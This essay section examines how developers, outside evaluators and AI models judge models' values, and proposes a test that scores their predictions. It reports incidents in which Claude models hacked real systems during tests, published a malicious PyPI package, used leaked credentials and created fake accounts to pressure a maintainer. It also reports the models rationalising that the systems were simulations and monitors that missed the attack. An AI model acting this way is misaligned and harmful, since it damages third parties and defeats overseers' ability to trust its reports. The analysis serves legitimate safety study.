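A company that has trained a model to be honest and careful has a commercial reason to conclude that it succeeded. Its staff also want the effort to have been worthwhile, like parents in the justification version of the generational stake. But a developer can also gain from stressing danger, since a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. After Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems, Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raised the possibility that the disclosure was marketing. Anthropic also wants AI companies to slow down together, and it cited the incidents in support. We therefore can't predict from a developer's stake which way its judgement will lean.

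The same person can even be reassuring about some models and worried about others. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. The reassuring judgement is about products already on sale, where a developer has the most interest in good news, though it could still be right.

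Anthropic's 2026 statements include one clear error, which was on the reassuring side. It concerned break-ins by Claude during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to get into another machine and find hidden data. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents and treated them mostly as operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet it had reached was a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints. One is about a letter to Congress, later walked back, in which the company denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals.

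By September Anthropic had changed its mind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it judged the models' conduct misaligned and described two failings. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its beliefs.

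A parent with a stake might well have made the July judgement, but probably not the September one. Haste could explain the July judgement just as well, since Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. But another hopeful sign from July also failed to hold up. Constellation Research quotes Anthropic as saying that the model recognised a real target and stopped unprompted only in the most recent of the three cases, though Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from so few. When Anthropic later restarted that model from various points in the transcript, it mostly went on attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

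In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August between these two judgements, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February rating may have been right at the time, because the company had built more capable models since then.

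Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report was nowhere near good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

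The risk rating is therefore a poor guide to the models' values. A model that would deceive its developer but can't do much damage poses a low risk today. If the rating is low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, the next model could be much more dangerous with the same values.

### What the model reports about itself

Unlike the child in the stake hypothesis, who exaggerates differences from the parents, a model is more likely to exaggerate its agreement with its developers. Developers train models on text in which an AI expresses the values they intend. This training changes how a model describes itself but may change its conduct less, so the model can overstate its agreement without any desire for approval.

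Models can describe some of their learned tendencies correctly. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour. The models could often describe it when asked, and one that wrote insecure code described its code as insecure. However, nobody had trained these models to describe themselves differently. A commercial model has had a lot of training in how to talk about its values, so its self-descriptions may be less accurate.

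Anthropic's investigation of its most serious incident is a much less favourable example. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, it repeatedly called all this a simulation.

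Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, while the original model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Part of that gap comes from the method, since the researchers asked the copies directly and the original had to raise the question itself. So they also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided on the upload, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to roughly 15% about 180 actions later, and was near zero by the time the model published the package.

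This is fairly close to what Bengtson and Kuypers meant by a stake, because the same judge interpreted the same kind of evidence differently once it was committed to a course of action. It doesn't show that the model had a motive, though, since models tend to continue what is already in their context. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three more turns of its own work had followed the reminder.

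The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers presented the question as a private note that its operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% for an ordinary question). Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but we would expect a difference in this direction if the model gave more reassuring reports when the developer was reading.

Even an accurate report may not help much in predicting what a model does. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. It gave up the upload only when a line of text stated explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way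 to upload the package in 22% of runs.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same mismatch in a separate incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

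No standard correction for self-reports will work, because models err in different ways. An internal research model in Anthropic's study admitted its biased reasoning when questioned. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed without checking that it was allowed to attack. When pressed on why it was continuing despite admitting a possible risk, Mythos 5 withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

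Despite all this, Anthropic's researchers trust the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than their other methods, because they have the most experience interpreting them. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words can produce fabricated details, and reruns of edited transcripts may not be realistic. Anthropic also gives Claude a say in the overall verdict through a section of the *Risk Report* in which Claude reviews the risk assessment.

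### When models grade models

No company has enough staff to read everything its models write. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. Any judgement about a model's conduct at this scale depends on another model's reading of the transcripts.

A language model used as a judge may favour answers like its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked language models to grade summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than others that human judges considered equally good. This is not direct evidence about values, but a model with the same bias could easily rate an outlook highly because it resembles its own. Zhang and colleagues took this risk when they used OpenAI's o3 to help judge whether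 o3 had complied with its specification, although models from two other companies also voted.

A grader can also adopt the error it is supposed to catch. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that read a model's chain of thought afterwards missed the PyPI attack because they accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's own staff had accepted the same reasoning in July. When a model, its monitor and its developer agree, the monitor and the developer may therefore just be repeating the model's opinion.

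The researchers had more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates. Suppose, for example, that 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain a violation, and a grader catches 90% of the violations but also flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 90 + 198 = 288 transcripts, or 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. If a second version of the model has violations in 2% of transcripts, the grader will flag 3.8%. The grader correctly rates the second version as worse, and the measured difference of 0.9 percentage points is close to the true difference of one. But the share it flags rises by only about 30%, although violations have doubled.

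The comparison only works if the grader makes the same kinds of error about both versions. If it is more lenient towards the version whose writing resembles its own, it could rank the wrong version higher. A sample that people grade by hand, without knowing which version wrote what, would reveal this bias.

### Outside evaluators and critics

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments at least four times and agreed with the overall rating each time. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) warned that the evaluations could miss some misaligned reasoning, which now looks like good judgement. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. The October review of misalignment risk followed, and then METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk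 Report* (2026), on the risks of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that this risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

Part of the case in March was that the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. But in January, an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test. Anthropic discovered this only in August, when it was assembling material to share with METR and found a set of transcripts it had missed. An incident in testing doesn't directly contradict a claim about public use, but it shows that having no known incidents is weak evidence when the search for them is incomplete. It also suggests that preparing for outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers read anything.

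Critics doubt that METR is much of an outsider. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it were held to the standards for accountants.

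Such ties could make a reviewer lenient, but people who move between the two organisations may bring other leanings. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he was joining METR because he believes competition makes every leading company underinvest in safety. He knows Anthropic from working there and has publicly committed himself to the view that the danger is serious. It is hard to say which would influence his judgement more.

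Access is a more practical problem. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review on Anthropic's internal report alone, so their agreement is hardly independent evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. METR saw far more material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers can check little of the reasoning behind them.

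AISI had the advantage of running its own tests, but it also had a different kind of stake in the results. In July 2026 it gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. The model took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. An evaluator whose test went wrong has reason to blame the model, and a developer has reason to blame the test. AISI (2026) blamed both. It wrote that test environments must prevent harm whatever the model does, and it investigated the model's conduct separately from Anthropic.

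The two investigations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. A developer would naturally prefer to credit the training. In a replication of the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A model that recognises a test may therefore behave better because it is being observed, or worse because its actions seem to have no real consequences.

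Commentators without a model or a test to defend also disagree, often along professional lines. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers mostly saw this year's incidents as failures of alignment, while security practitioners mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions. Each group found the kind of failure it knows best, which looks a little like projection. Kapoor and Narayanan think that investing in control of AI agents will do more good than investing in alignment. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, so outsiders can be too optimistic as well.

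### Scoring the judges

Listing every judge's interests doesn't tell us who is right. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies may simply have trained their models to do well on the benchmarks they report. But we could find out who predicts a model's behaviour best with a test based on the family studies in which parents and children guessed each other's answers.

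The test should use a behaviour that the specification calls for in some situations and not in others, such as asking a person for permission before acting. Someone with no stake in the result writes a few hundred situations. Before anyone measures the behaviour, the developer, an outside evaluator and the model each submit predictions of how often the model will ask in each situation. Testers then run the model many times in every situation and use its logs to count how often it asked.

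The truth-and-bias equation can separate the errors if the rate the developer intended replaces the judge's own position. Projection then means predicting what the model is supposed to do. A developer may do this out of hope, as parents did in Barni's study, and a model may do it because it has learned to describe itself that way. The invented example below uses four situations to keep the arithmetic simple.

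| The model's task | Intended rate of asking | Actual rate | Developer's prediction | Outside evaluator's prediction | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old customer records | 100% | 60% | 85% | 50% | 100% |
| E-mail 5,000 customers | 100% | 80% | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| Rename a file | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct a typing error | 0% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

The model asks 40% of the time on average. The developer and the model both predict 50%, a directional bias of 10 points, while the outside evaluator predicts 30%, which is 10 points too low. The other two measures separate them further.

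| Judge | Directional bias | Accuracy | Projection | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | +10 points | 0.25 | 0.6 | 15 points |
| Outside evaluator | −10 points | 0.5 | 0.2 | 12 points |
| Model | +10 points | 0 | 1 | 24 points |

The model's predictions repeat the specification, so anyone with a copy could have made them. Yet they correlate at .95 with its actual behaviour, because the model mostly asks more often where it should. A researcher who reported only that correlation would wrongly conclude that the model is excellent at predicting its own behaviour. The outside evaluator's pessimism is less of a problem. If it is consistent, adding 10 points to each prediction reduces the typical error to about 7.

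Each judge predicts hundreds of situations, so testers can estimate these numbers for a single judge, whereas the family studies estimated them only for a whole sample. It would also be worth measuring how much the outside evaluator projects from other companies' models, since an evaluator who has tested many models may assume that the next one will be much the same.

The experience with Mythos 5 suggests some precautions. Testers should ask the model what it will do, because Mythos 5 could say that an action would harm people and still take it. They should ask before and during the task, both openly and in a private note, to see whether the answers change. They should use human judgement or simple counts to decide the outcomes, so that a grader's preferences don't become the standard.

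Binder, Chua and colleagues carried out part of such a test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one language model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own answers better, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain. This worked on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, and the study didn't compare the models' predictions with those of developers or outside evaluators.

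Even the full test couldn't score predictions about disasters so rare that no feasible number of runs would produce one. If the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, every judge would also be scored against behaviour that doesn't match real use. The *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Testers could reduce this problem by taking situations from real use and checking the predictions against what the model does there. A developer could train on the situations after each round, so the next round would need new ones.

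### Does the comparison with families mislead?

There are good reasons to distrust the comparison. Unlike a mother, who can't rewrite her son's answers to a questionnaire, a developer trains its model in how to answer, so a model that agrees with its developer may only be repeating the developer's opinion. Survey researchers also take the son's answers as the truth about his values, whereas a model's statements about itself must themselves be tested.

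The motives also differ. Bengtson and Kuypers explained bias by what parents and children want, and a model may want nothing. Their claim about children has mostly failed for the families it was meant to describe, so it would be odd to rely on it for software. Talk of parents and children could also make a model's unintended value sound like a normal part of growing up. A grown daughter is entitled to reject her parents' values, but a developer that finds an unintended value in its model is expected to address it.

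These objections to borrowing the theory are mostly right, but the prediction test borrows only a method, which is to question both sides separately and compare each guess with what it was meant to predict. The method would work equally well if no judge had a stake in the answer, because people also err through haste, habit or lack of information. It would have helped Anthropic in July, when the company mistakenly accepted the model's account of what it believed before checking that account against what the model did.

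The first objection does require a change to the method. Because a developer influences what its model says about itself, the model's correct prediction about itself isn't enough to show self-knowledge. Testers should compare that prediction with one made from the specification alone, and count the model's prediction as evidence only when it is more accurate.
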